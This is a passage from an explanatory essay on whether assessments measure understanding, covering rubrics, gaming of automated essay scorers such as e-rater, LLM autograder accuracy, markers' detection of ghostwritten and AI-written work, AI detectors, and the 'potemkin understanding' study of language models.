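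Torrance and his colleagues found that clearer criteria had helped more learners stay on their courses and gain qualifications. Tutors could see what an award required, so they coached learners towards it. They commented on drafts for learners to rewrite, helped them choose evidence for their portfolios and asked leading questions while observing them at work. Torrance and his colleagues question what these learners were succeeding at. The more closely a tutor guides someone through a list of requirements, the less that person has to work out. In the worst case, they write, "criteria compliance" replaces learning. Torrance repeats this warning in *Assessment as learning?* (2007).

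Their interviews and observations are good evidence of how tutors and learners behaved, but weaker evidence that learners understood less than they would have with vaguer criteria. Showing that would require comparing the two. Säljö's experiment, in which many students learned to summarise chapters without understanding them, suggests the worry is justified, as does an argument Daisy Christodoulou made in 2017. As the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* summarises it, a rubric can lead teachers and students to concentrate on reproducing the listed items superficially, and original answers may then go unrecognised.

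Criteria compliance also weakens a marker's evidence of understanding. If few students have been told that a good history essay "considers more than one interpretation", an essay that does so probably comes from someone who saw that the sources conflict. Once every student has the criteria, many will add a paragraph beginning "However, other historians disagree". The criterion still describes good essays, but it is less useful for telling students who saw the conflict from those who only read the rubric.

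### What rubrics do well

Defenders of rubrics can point out that markers agree poorly without them. In a 1961 study by Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton of the Educational Testing Service, 53 readers from several professions sorted 300 student essays into nine grades without common criteria. More than nine in ten essays received at least seven different grades. In such a system, a student's result depends heavily on who reads the essay, which is unfair even if each reader is thoughtful.

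Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in 2007 and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more consistent, especially when they are analytic and specific to the topic, and when markers get training or sample answers. They did not find that a rubric by itself makes the judgements valid. Under the statistics rubric, for example, a hundred trained markers could all rank the wrong answer higher by giving the polished one seven marks and the blunt one six.

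Explicit criteria also benefit students. *Transparency in Assessment*, by Jönsson and Prins, reports research in which such criteria improved students' performance, reduced their anxiety and helped them plan and monitor their work. Students who have no educated relatives or experienced tutors to tell them what markers want probably gain most from written criteria. Keeping the criteria secret wouldn't stop people from writing for the marker. Metzger had no rubric, and the freshmen who graded Perry's two history answers had worked out the faculty's preferences for themselves.

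*Beyond Fairness and Consistency in Grading* (2020) cites three further reasons for using rubrics to award final grades: legitimacy, affordability and accountability. A student who disputes a mark can point to a particular row of the rubric, which is hard to do when the mark reflects an overall impression. These are good reasons to have a rubric, but they don't show that an answer that satisfies it came from someone who understands the material.

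### Page's essay grader

Ellis Page, an education researcher at the University of Connecticut, began building a program to grade essays in the mid-1960s. Computers of the time couldn't follow an argument, but they could count features that tend to accompany the qualities that markers care about, such as good diction. Page called the qualities "trins", from "intrinsic", and the countable features "proxes", from "approximation". His proxes included essay length, the number of commas, average word length and how common the words were.

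Page started with essays that people had already marked. The program then found the weights that brought this formula as close as possible to the human marks:

predicted mark = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each *x* is a measurement, such as the number of words, and each weight *b* is the number of marks that one more unit of that measurement adds. Once the weights were fixed, the program could mark new essays. Its marks agreed with those of a human judge about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

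The formula works because students who know many uncommon words have often read a lot, and those who have read a lot often argue better. Page needed only a stable link between long words and good arguments among the students whose essays he was marking. He didn't need to believe that the words improved the arguments.

The link can break once students know about the formula. Suppose the weights add one mark for every extra 100 words. A student who pads an essay with 200 empty words gains two marks without improving it. If everyone added the same padding, all the marks would rise but the ranking would stay the same, and the program would still agree with human markers about who wrote best. If only some students know the trick, the ranking changes and the program partly measures who has had coaching. A check on essays written before the coaching began would not reveal this.

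### Fooling e-rater

ETS developed a more sophisticated program called e-rater and began using it in 1999, alongside human readers, on the admission test for business schools. It analysed sentence structure, searched for words and phrases that signal the steps of an argument, and compared an essay's vocabulary with that of essays already marked. These features are closer to what markers value than a count of commas, but a writer can still supply them without having an argument.

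ETS tested whether its own essay-scoring program, e-rater, could be fooled. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Donald Powers and colleagues told writing experts in detail how the program worked and invited them to write essays that it would score higher or lower than they deserved. To measure e-rater's error, the researchers compared its scores with those of two trained readers. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. One expert wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times, and e-rater gave the essay its top score.

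Les Perelman, who had directed undergraduate writing at MIT, became e-rater's best-known critic. Michael Winerip reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that Perelman wrote a 716-word essay padded with more than a dozen nonsensical sentences, and e-rater gave it 6 out of 6. A well-argued essay of 567 words got a 5. Another of Perelman's essays, which also got a 6, blamed the cost of college on greedy teaching assistants, claiming that they earned six times as much as college presidents and had private jets. ETS did not dispute that e-rater couldn't check facts.

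In 2014 Perelman and a group of students built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. Given up to three keywords, it produces a meaningless essay of grammatical sentences full of rare words. When Perelman demonstrated it to *The Chronicle of Higher Education* with the keyword "privacy", a commercial grading program called MY Access! gave the essay 5.4 out of 6. Another grading program, e-rater, also gave BABEL's essays high scores.

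The generator is better evidence about the programs than about students, because few people could write fluent nonsense of that kind in an exam, and anyone who could would have an unusually large vocabulary. On the graduate admission test, ETS also had a person read each essay, and called in a second reader when that person's score differed too much from e-rater's, so nonsense should have failed. A student practising alone with grading software has no human reader to catch the program's mistakes, and may learn from the scores that long words and padding are good writing.

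ETS responded with a filter, which its researchers Aoife Cahill, Martin Chodorow and Michael Flor described in 2018. It recognises BABEL's essays so that e-rater could flag them as unsuitable for automatic scoring. This works against one generator with a recognisable style, but it doesn't enable e-rater to detect whether an essay makes sense. Such a filter would detect little in a student's essay whose sentences are individually sensible but never add up to a reason, as in the polished statistics answer.

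### How closely do language models agree with markers?

A language model can do much of what e-rater could not. It can follow a paragraph's argument, detect repetition and reject the claim that teaching assistants have private jets. Developers can also give it the rubric a person would use, so they don't need to choose proxies.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 235 argumentative essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 18. Expert readers had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. When the researchers gave a model the experts' rubric in a single prompt, its average error was between 12% and 14% of the scale, or about two-thirds of a point. Three administrative assistants who had completed a short training module marked 47 of the essays with the same rubric, and GPT-4.1's average error was about 3 percentage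 points smaller than theirs. This is useful for anyone choosing between a model and non-expert markers, although a comparison with three people can't settle much. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also well behind the best ones available by 2026.

A model can agree closely with experts without recognising understanding. Dev and colleagues treated the experts' scores as correct, so a model that reproduced the experts' tendency to overrate polished writing would have looked more accurate. The essays they used, like Page's original ones, also came from students who weren't trying to fool a program, so a low average error doesn't show how a model would score an essay by a student who was.

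Agreement is harder to achieve when each criterion counts separately. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to mark answers to four university chemistry questions, each with six to eight yes-or-no criteria. The model matched the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. With five marked examples, it matched them on 80.7%, because 54 decisions that had differed from the graders' now matched and 32 that had matched now differed. A much smaller program that other researchers had trained on marked answers from the same course reached 86.8%.

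If a model marks criteria correctly 78% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all eight criteria right for only about 14% of students (0.78⁸), or 18% if its accuracy is 80.7%. The total mark may still be close, because wrongly crediting one criterion can offset wrongly refusing another. But an examiner can't tell from a close total whether a student supplied one essential reason.

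### Polish, padding and false claims

Testing whether a judge model rewards polish requires answers whose style and content differ in quality. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 short chatbot conversations for this purpose, some of them naturally written but factually wrong. Gemini 3 Flash scored each conversation on six criteria, one at a time. Its factual accuracy scores agreed with the reference labels 87% of the time, so it usually noticed errors when it judged accuracy alone. Overall it was lenient, and its scores averaged 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

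The model was poor at recognising padding. It identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. These were artificial conversations, not student essays, and other models may not share this weakness. Even so, students can easily pad an essay, and padding had already inflated e-rater's scores.

No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* describes a test of whether judges notice errors while forming an overall judgement of an essay, rather than checking accuracy as a separate criterion. The organisation runs school assessments in England, including one in which human and AI judges assessed about 4,000 essays on the Battle of Hastings. Staff had an AI system list every factual claim in a sample of the essays and decide whether each was true, then reviewed the results. They expected the more accurate essays to have slightly higher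 scores, but essays with more false statements scored better on average.

No More Marking's explanation is that ambitious students write more and so have more chances to be wrong. One of the highest-scoring essays begins by dating the Battle of Hastings to 14 February 1066, eight months too early, but then discusses how Harold's army had suffered from an earlier battle and a long march. One of the lowest-scoring essays is very short and has no errors. Teachers and AI judges were surely right to prefer the first essay.

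This explanation is plausible, but the result doesn't show whether the judges noticed the errors. They might have seen the wrong date and sensibly decided that it mattered little, or they might have missed it, and either would produce the same correlation. A researcher could test this by changing a true statement in an essay to a false one and comparing the scores of the two versions. The choice of statement would matter. Moving the battle to February leaves the argument about Harold's tired army intact. If the essay instead claimed that his army had rested for a month, the argument would fail, and a judge who gave the same score would not be following it.

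### What a better rubric can change

Dev and colleagues found that a more detailed rubric often didn't help with these failures. They had a model break the essay rubric into smaller criteria, then tuned the weights on artificial essays. None of the five judge models came closer to the experts' scores this way than with the plain rubric, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error rose from 13.6% to 18.0%. A rewritten rubric with more examples and explicit rules made little difference for most of the models.

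Checking each criterion separately was more promising for factual answers. On 48 biology questions, each with its own list of required elements, Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked one element at a time. The larger GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with separate checks, though the difference could be chance. This may be because smaller models have trouble applying many criteria at once and larger ones don't.

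Rao and Callison-Burch nevertheless make separate judgements the default in their software, because a good impression on one criterion can otherwise influence how the others are judged. This may be compatible with the RAND findings. Dev and colleagues measured how close each method came to the experts' overall scores. If good phrasing influenced those experts, a method that stopped phrasing from affecting the other criteria would agree with them less. Separate judgements could therefore be better for finding out whether a particular reason is missing, even if they predict an expert's grade less accurately.

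No More Marking opposes detailed criteria for essays for a different reason. Under a strict rubric, a student who gives the wrong date for a battle loses marks, but one who doesn't know the date and leaves it out does not. Students and teachers soon learn that short, cautious essays are safest. The organisation, which sells an assessment service based on overall comparisons of essays, recommends judging each essay as a whole and testing facts in a separate quiz.

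A quiz of that kind would have caught Metzger. He got a D on the Harvard test's short factual questions, which looks odd next to the A− he got for an essay about a book. Such a quiz would help much less with the polished statistics answer, because its writer may well know every definition in the course.

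## Can markers tell when a student did not write the work?

Metzger wrote his own essay in a proctored exam, but students who write at home may submit someone else's work. A marker who credits a student with understanding assumes that the student wrote the essay, and until chatbots arrived, the main threat to that assumption was contract cheating. Researchers have tested how well markers notice it by buying assignments, so that they know which ones were ghostwritten.

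### Markers who suspect nothing

For *Ghostwriters guaranteeing grades?* (2016), Lines bought two history essays, one undergraduate and one master's, from each of 13 ghostwriting companies. Three academics graded all 26, believing that real students had written them and that the purpose was to check grading consistency. Based on their average grades, 11 of the 13 undergraduate essays and seven of the 13 master's essays passed. One essay at each level earned a high distinction, according to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016), and the master's essays that failed had often misunderstood the question.

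Lines also ran the essays through Turnitin, a program that compares submissions with existing texts. It found copying in only three of them. Ghostwriters produce a new essay for each customer, so there is usually nothing to match.

Lines writes in Capstone Editing's *Universities Fail to Deal with the Newest Form of Plagiarism*, her own account of the study, that 24 of the 26 essays contained referencing errors and only nine followed her instructions. Some title pages still had blank spaces for the student's details. Some sentences made no sense because the writer had swapped words using a thesaurus. But students make careless mistakes too, and Lines thinks a professor with 200 papers to grade in three days will attribute such errors to the student's inattention.

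She concluded that academics can hardly ever detect ghostwriting when students take precautions. She never asked the academics to look for it, so her experiment doesn't quite support this conclusion, but it does show that they don't notice ghostwriting unprompted. Medway, Roper and Gillooly found the same in 2018, when ten markers who didn't know about the study graded two bought assignments and suspected neither.

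### Markers who know to look

In a pilot study, Phillip Dawson and Wendy Sutherland-Smith of Deakin University in Australia had seven experienced markers each grade the same 20 second-year psychology assignments, and told them that some might be bought. Six of the 20 had been bought. The markers flagged 62% of the bought work (their sensitivity) and rightly left 96% of the genuine work unflagged (their specificity). Counting each marker's verdict separately, they flagged about 26 of 42 bought assignments and about four of 98 genuine ones.

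With so few verdicts, the true rates could be quite different. The 95% confidence intervals are 46% to 76% for sensitivity and 89% to 99% for specificity. Times Higher Education's *‘Undetectable’ ghostwriters rumbled by markers* (2017) reported that some markers wrongly flagged as much as 11% of genuine work. This looks like a misreading of the 89% lower limit for specificity. Each marker saw 14 genuine assignments, so one false flag would have been 7% and two would have been 14%.

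The larger study that followed had less favourable results. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018), in *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?*, recruited 15 markers from psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology. Each marker judged 20 assignments, attended a three-hour workshop and then judged 20 new ones. Each set of 20 included six bought assignments. In the workshop, markers from the same course argued about four of the assignments that had misled them most, learned which ones were bought, and listed warning signs.

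| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought work that markers flagged (sensitivity) | 58% | 82% |
| Genuine work that markers left unflagged (specificity) | 83% | 87% |
| Flags that were right | 59% | 73% |

Only the rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. The rise was large, but there was no comparison group of markers who skipped the workshop, so practice alone or an easier second bundle might explain it. Results also varied a lot between subjects. Sensitivity in marketing rose from 33% to 100%, but marketing had only two markers, whose combined correct flags rose from four to 12.

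The specificity figures are more worrying, because experienced markers wrongly suspected about one genuine assignment in six before the workshop, significantly more than in the pilot. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith assumed that the work students volunteered was genuine. If a few of those students had bought theirs, the markers did slightly better than the figures show, but students who cheated seem unlikely to volunteer the evidence.

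Dawson and Sutherland-Smith next worked with Mark Ricksen of Turnitin to test an early version of Authorship Investigate, a program that compares an assignment with the same student's previous work. Twenty-four markers from five courses each judged 20 assignments, again including six bought ones. They then read the program's report on each assignment and could change their judgments. They caught 48% of the bought assignments before reading the reports and 59% after, a gain of about 16 out of 144, with no significant change in false flags.

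Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* (2019) called this a limited improvement, which seems right. Turnitin paid for the trial, though everyone involved had agreed beforehand to publish the results whatever they were. Some of the gain may have come simply from markers taking a second look. The method also relies on a student's earlier work being genuine. If a student has used the same ghostwriter since the first term, the style will be consistent across all their work.

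### What gives a bought assignment away

The markers in the pilot most often flagged an assignment because it didn't address the key questions, was poorly structured, lacked sections such as tables or figures, or contained little psychological theory. In one example from *How to detect contract cheating* (Sutherland-Smith, Dawson and Dullaghan, 2018), the task asked for psychological theory on development, but the ghostwriters supplied medical theory on it. Bought work also tended to leave out key theorists covered in the course. Ghostwriters were especially bad at reflections, where students discuss what they did and learned, and sometimes left them out.

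TEQSA's *Detection*, a guide from Australia's higher education regulator, adds two similar signs: an assignment that seems to answer a different question, and a reflection that doesn't match the class it describes.

These are failures of substance. A competent ghostwriter can write good paragraphs on almost anything, but has not sat through the lectures and may not know which theories of development the course means. They also can't describe what went wrong in Tuesday's practical unless they were there or heard about it. Polished writing doesn't supply this missing knowledge, and a marker who teaches the course can see that it is missing. Presumably this is why Sutherland-Smith and colleagues advise markers to rely on their knowledge of the discipline, and say that expertise in detecting cheating is not enough.

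A student who skipped the lectures but wrote their own essay has the same gaps, and may also misread the question, cite the wrong theorists and forget the table. Many of the false flags may have come from work like this, although the published figures don't show whether they did.

Some of the other signs are unrelated to the essay's substance. One marker in the pilot mentioned a formal writing style. TEQSA suggests checking whether the file's author name differs from the student's, or whether the document uses Indian English when Australian English would be normal. These clues may help to identify an author, but they don't show what the author understood. They can also mislead, because an international student may well have a laptop set to Indian English.

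It is also unclear how well any single cue works, because the cues are reasons markers gave for their decisions and nobody has tested them one at a time. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith chose not to speculate in print about what made the bought work in the training study detectable. The warning signs their markers listed differed between courses more than they overlapped, and ghostwriting companies would have found a published list useful.

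### Gaps between coursework and exams

A university can also look for suspicious patterns in marks without reading any essays. Clare, Walker and Hobson did this in 2017 with 3,798 results from 1,459 students, covering one year at an Australian law school. Most courses combined an essay or report written at home with a supervised exam. A student who buys essays should do unusually well on the work written at home and badly on the exam.

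On average, students scored 4.4 percentage points higher on work written at home than in exams. In 8.1% of results the gap was at least 25 points, and 31 students had a gap that large more than once. Clare and his colleagues treat repeated gaps as a possible sign of habitual cheating.

The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than it looks. About 308 results had a gap of 25 points or more. If those gaps had fallen on the 1,459 students at random, about 28 students would have had two or more, close to the 31 in the data. A different rule, which flagged students with at least 70% for the essay and at most 50% in the exam, gave slightly stronger evidence. It flagged 15 students more than once, compared with about ten expected by chance.

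The large gaps also clustered in particular courses, including five of the eight criminology courses. Those courses may have set essays that are easy to outsource, or exams that were too hard. Clare and his colleagues had no confirmed cases of cheating to compare with the marks, so they could not calculate sensitivity or specificity, and they acknowledge that some of the students may just be terrible at exams. A large gap would also appear if a student working alone stitched an essay together from books without understanding the material, and then could not answer the exam questions. That gap would be a false alarm for a university investigating misconduct, but it would correctly alert a marker who wants to know whether the student understands the subject.

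### Why most flags can be wrong

In the Deakin experiments, 30% of the assignments were bought, because the researchers needed enough of them to measure sensitivity. The share in ordinary marking is probably much lower. Across surveys published since 2014, about 16% of students admitted to paying for work, while some other surveys found between 1% and 8%. The share of essays that are bought should be lower still, because few of these students will have bought every essay they handed in.

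The rarer bought essays are, the less a flag means. If *p* is the share of essays that students have bought, *s* is the markers' sensitivity and *c* is their specificity, then

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

Suppose that a department receives 1,000 essays, of which 50 are bought. Markers as good as those in the pilot will flag 31 of the 50 (62%). They will also flag 4% of the 950 genuine essays, which is 38. So they will flag 69 essays and be wrong about more than half of them. With the rates from the larger study, the result is much worse:

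| Markers | Bought essays flagged, out of 50 | Genuine essays flagged, out of 950 | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot study | 31 | 38 | 45% |
| Larger study, before the workshop | 29 | 162 | 15% |
| Larger study, after the workshop | 41 | 124 | 25% |

Specificity matters so much here because there are 19 genuine essays for every bought one. The trained markers catch ten more bought essays than the pilot's markers do, but they also suspect 86 more honest students.

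In the pilot's case, a flag raises the chance of an essay being a bought one from 5% to 45%, which is reason enough to look further, for example by talking to the student. But Australian universities decide these cases on the balance of probabilities, according to TEQSA, so a panel must find it more likely than not that someone else did the work. A flag alone doesn't meet that standard in any row of the table.

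If a second marker as good as those in the pilot flagged the same essay, and the two markers' mistakes were unrelated, the chance that it was bought would rise to about 93%. But two markers on the same course will probably make some of the same mistakes. An essay with none of the theory from the lectures will look suspicious to both, even if the student wrote it but missed the lectures.

### AI-written exam scripts

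A student with a chatbot doesn't need to pay anyone or wait for delivery. Chatbots also weaken the cues that helped the Deakin markers, because a student can paste in the assignment guide and lecture slides and get back an essay that names the right theorists.

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment like Lines's with GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. They set up 33 fake student accounts at the University of Reading and submitted 63 AI-written scripts to five online psychology exams, for which real students submitted 1,134 scripts. Some exams asked for short answers and others for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a line about length and references, and submitted its answers almost unedited.

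Markers missed 94% of the AI scripts and, on average, marked them about half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. Nobody had told the markers about the experiment, so their results should be compared with those of the markers in Lines's study, who suspected nothing, rather than with the 62% at Deakin. Students would probably edit an AI answer before submitting it, which should make it harder to spot. Times Higher Education's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus* notes that the researchers thought it very likely that some real students had also used AI without the markers noticing, so the real scripts were not a clean comparison group.

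Warning markers doesn't seem to help as much with AI as it did with ghostwriters. Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, told experienced markers at two British universities that some of the work they were marking came from AI. The markers had student papers, student papers modified by AI, and papers written entirely by ChatGPT, and in general they could not tell them apart. A partly rewritten paper is harder to detect than a bought one, so this doesn't prove that AI writing is harder to detect than ghostwriting.

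Many universities had hoped that "authentic" assignments, which imitate tasks from working life, would be harder to fake. Kofinas and colleagues used nine assignments of varying authenticity and found that it made very little difference. A study funded by the awarding body NCFE was slightly more encouraging. Its 43 markers graded almost 1,000 scripts and flagged those they suspected. FE Week reported that the tasks hardest to fake included reflecting on one's own work practice and writing for a particular audience. Ghostwriters also struggled with reflections, probably because, like chatbots, they had not had the experiences they were describing.

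Kofinas and colleagues also found that markers gave good student papers lower marks than the same papers had received the first time. The researchers suspect that markers who knew some of the work was by AI took marks off anything that seemed "too perfect". If so, honest students can lose marks without anyone accusing them of anything. This explanation is reasonable but unproven. The researchers chose these papers partly for their high marks, and papers that do well once tend to do a little worse when marked again, because some of them were lucky the first time.

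People don't do better in live typed conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with current AI systems. Three of them, when suitably prompted, passed for human at least half the time, so the judges did no better than chance. The judges had only short exchanges with strangers, and a tutor who has taught a student for a year has more to go on. But many markers have never met the students whose work they grade, and often don't know their names.

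### AI detectors

Several companies sell programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. Scarfe and colleagues summarise the programs' early record, which was poor. OpenAI withdrew its detector, which recognised only 26% of AI-written text. Turnitin first advertised that its detector caught 97% of such text and wrongly flagged less than 1% of human writing. If 50 of 1,000 essays came from a chatbot, such a program would catch 48 or 49 of them and wrongly flag fewer than ten honest students' essays, which is far better than the markers in the table did. But Turnitin then found that results in real use differed from its laboratory results, and that false alarms were more common when the program attributed less than a fifth of a document to AI.

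Other researchers found that detectors flagged people writing in a second language more often than native speakers. GPTZero, another detector company, advised teachers not to punish students based on its results.

An innocent student also finds it hard to contest an AI detector's result, because the detector gives a score with nothing to check it against. Text-matching software shows the original passage, so a student can point out that the match is a properly marked quotation. *Catching the wrong students* (July 2026), published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, called on universities to stop using detectors as the main evidence in misconduct cases until the detectors have been independently validated.

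It is hard to know how many students have been falsely accused because of AI detectors. The OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, says in its *Casework note* that it still gets few complaints about AI, almost all of them from students who have been through a misconduct procedure. That could mean that false accusations are rare, or that most accused students don't take their case to the OIA.

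The base rate is also different for AI. HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) found that 94% of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates said they used generative AI to help with assessed work. A marker learns little from knowing that a student used it, because some students ask a chatbot to explain a difficult article and then write the essay themselves, while others ask for the essay. Markers looking for ghostwriting had to work out whether someone else wrote the assignment, but with AI they have to work out how much of the thinking the student did, which even an accurate detector doesn't measure.

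### The English regulator's advice

England's university regulator, the Office for Students, wrote *Making AI work for students* (November 2026) with the charity Advance HE, drawing on conversations with more than 300 students and staff. The report concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assignments to a high standard without having the knowledge the assignments are meant to test. It also finds that detection tools don't reliably identify AI use, and that a university usually cannot establish for certain whether a student has followed its rules, which many students don't know.

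The conversations are good evidence of what universities are struggling with, but they don't provide new error rates for markers or software. In *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education*, McVitty (2026) found the conclusions fairly obvious, including that relying on detection won't work. In *Making AI work for students*, a summary by senior staff of the two bodies, Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) report that students were frustrated that their universities apparently couldn't tell human work from AI work. Some also felt pressure to use AI because it looked like the surest way to get a good grade.

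The Office for Students recommends designing assessments so that markers don't have to detect whether a student wrote the work. It thinks closed-book exams, presentations and other work in controlled conditions will often be most effective. Fleming and Harrison-Graves give the example of the University of Bath, which now requires every assessment either to take place in a closed setting without AI or to assume that students will use AI.

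In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost objects that exams without technology are a poor test of students' skills. The objection has some merit, because a three-hour handwritten paper can't show whether a student can plan a long piece of research, but neither can an unsupervised dissertation if a chatbot may have done the planning.

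Supervision largely establishes who wrote a script, but not whether the writer understood it. The first finding of *Trained to stop learning* (2026), published by the British higher education news site Wonkhe, is that the gap between handing in work and understanding it is older than AI, and that the design of assessments is widening it. The Göteborg students who learned to summarise chapters without understanding them had no help from a ghostwriter or chatbot.

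## Can a language model explain a concept that it cannot use?

GPT-4's exam scripts at the University of Reading got higher marks on average than those of real students. If a student had written them under supervision, most markers would conclude that the student understood some psychology. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that drawing the same conclusion about a language model requires the extra assumption that models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

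Their best-known example is about rhyme. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

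### Keystone questions

Mancoridis and colleagues start with the set X of all pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples of it. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1},

which assigns 1 to the texts it treats as valid and 0 to the others. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set Fₕ contains every interpretation that a person might have, so each member of Fₕ except f* is a human misunderstanding.

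No examiner can test a student on all of X. On this account, exams still work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S that exposes all such mistakes, so if f belongs to Fₕ and agrees with f* on every question in S, then f = f*.

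Suppose, for instance, that people can misunderstand the width of a confidence interval in only two ways. Some think that it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. Others think that it depends on what share of the population the researcher has measured. All three statements below are true:

| Statement | Person who believes in 1/*n* | Person who believes in population share | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
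| Quadrupling the sample halves the width | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| With the same sample size, a city ten times as large gives almost the same width | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Doubling the spread of the heights doubles the width | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The statements about quadrupling the sample and enlarging the city form a keystone, because anyone who accepts both has neither misunderstanding. The examiner can leave out the statement about spread because no person who passes would get it wrong, but the model passes and still gets it wrong.

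Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A model has it if its interpretation agrees with f* on a whole keystone and yet f ≠ f*. Each text that the model then gets wrong is a "potemkin". If Fₗ is the set of interpretations that models can have, human exams are valid for models when Fₗ = Fₕ. (It would be enough for Fₗ to contain nothing outside Fₕ.)

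Developers often test models on questions from school, university and medical exams. A model that gets 95% on a sample of such questions should get about 95% on more of the same kind. But the score doesn't guarantee that the model can do the tasks that examiners left out because people who pass can generally do them. Block's lookup table could do those tasks too, but a model with potemkin understanding would fail some of them.

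### Defining and using 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by using a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

Each model also had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, it decided whether an example fit the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). In generation, it wrote an example that met extra conditions. In editing, it changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section. The researchers graded some answers themselves, wrote programs to check most of the game theory answers, and hired psychologists to judge the answers about biases.

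The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they gave these shares of wrong answers:

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
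| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The published figures for classification are twice the actual error rates. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate to make 1 the score for guessing. Their overall figure of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. They didn't double the rates for generating and editing, where 0.40 means 40%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves the figures for all three tasks and so understates the error rates for generating and editing.

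The averages combine subjects with very different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task for which it had given a correct definition.

### Slips and hard tasks

Some of the tasks were hard in ways that have little to do with the concept. One game theory task concerned the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which players choose their actions at random and neither can gain by changing the odds. The model had to invent a game in which Player 1 takes Action 1 with a given probability, say 0.3. Player 2 must then do equally well with either of their own actions. If those pay *a* and *b* when Player 1 takes Action 1, and *c* and *d* when Player 1 takes Action 2, the model needs payoffs for which

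0.3(*a* − *b*) = 0.7(*d* − *c*).

Payoffs with *a* − *b* = 7 and *d* − *c* = 3 would work. Some prompts also required every number in the payoff table to be different. A student who understood the equilibrium could still make an arithmetic mistake or repeat a number.

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, so nobody knows how many mistakes a student who could define the concepts would make. They reply that people who understand a concept would avoid many of the models' failures, and their examples support this. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. When they asked it for a third side to go with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a length that doesn't work, although anything between 5 and 9 would. But they chose these examples to make the point, so the examples can't show what share of all the failures were this basic.

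The labels for psychological biases are also open to dispute. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists decided by majority vote whether each writer showed a particular bias. The models' classifications differed from the psychologists' 31% to 41% of the time, and most models differed more here than in either of the other subjects. Sensible people might disagree about some of these posts.

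Even the rhyming mistake could be a slip. "Soft" comes close to rhyming with "frost" and "lost", which end the poem's other two lines, so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong lines. The formal definition doesn't allow for slips, since a single wrong verdict makes f differ from f*. By that standard, most people have potemkin understanding of most things. The result is worrying because of the error rate, especially on easy tasks like the triangle.

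### People who can define what they cannot use

The LessWrong post also objects that a definition isn't a keystone for people, because students memorise definitions to pass exams. Dahlgren's economics students are evidence for this, because they had learned the terminology but apparently not the ideas behind it. In the notation above, Fₕ contains interpretations that get the definition right but the examples wrong.

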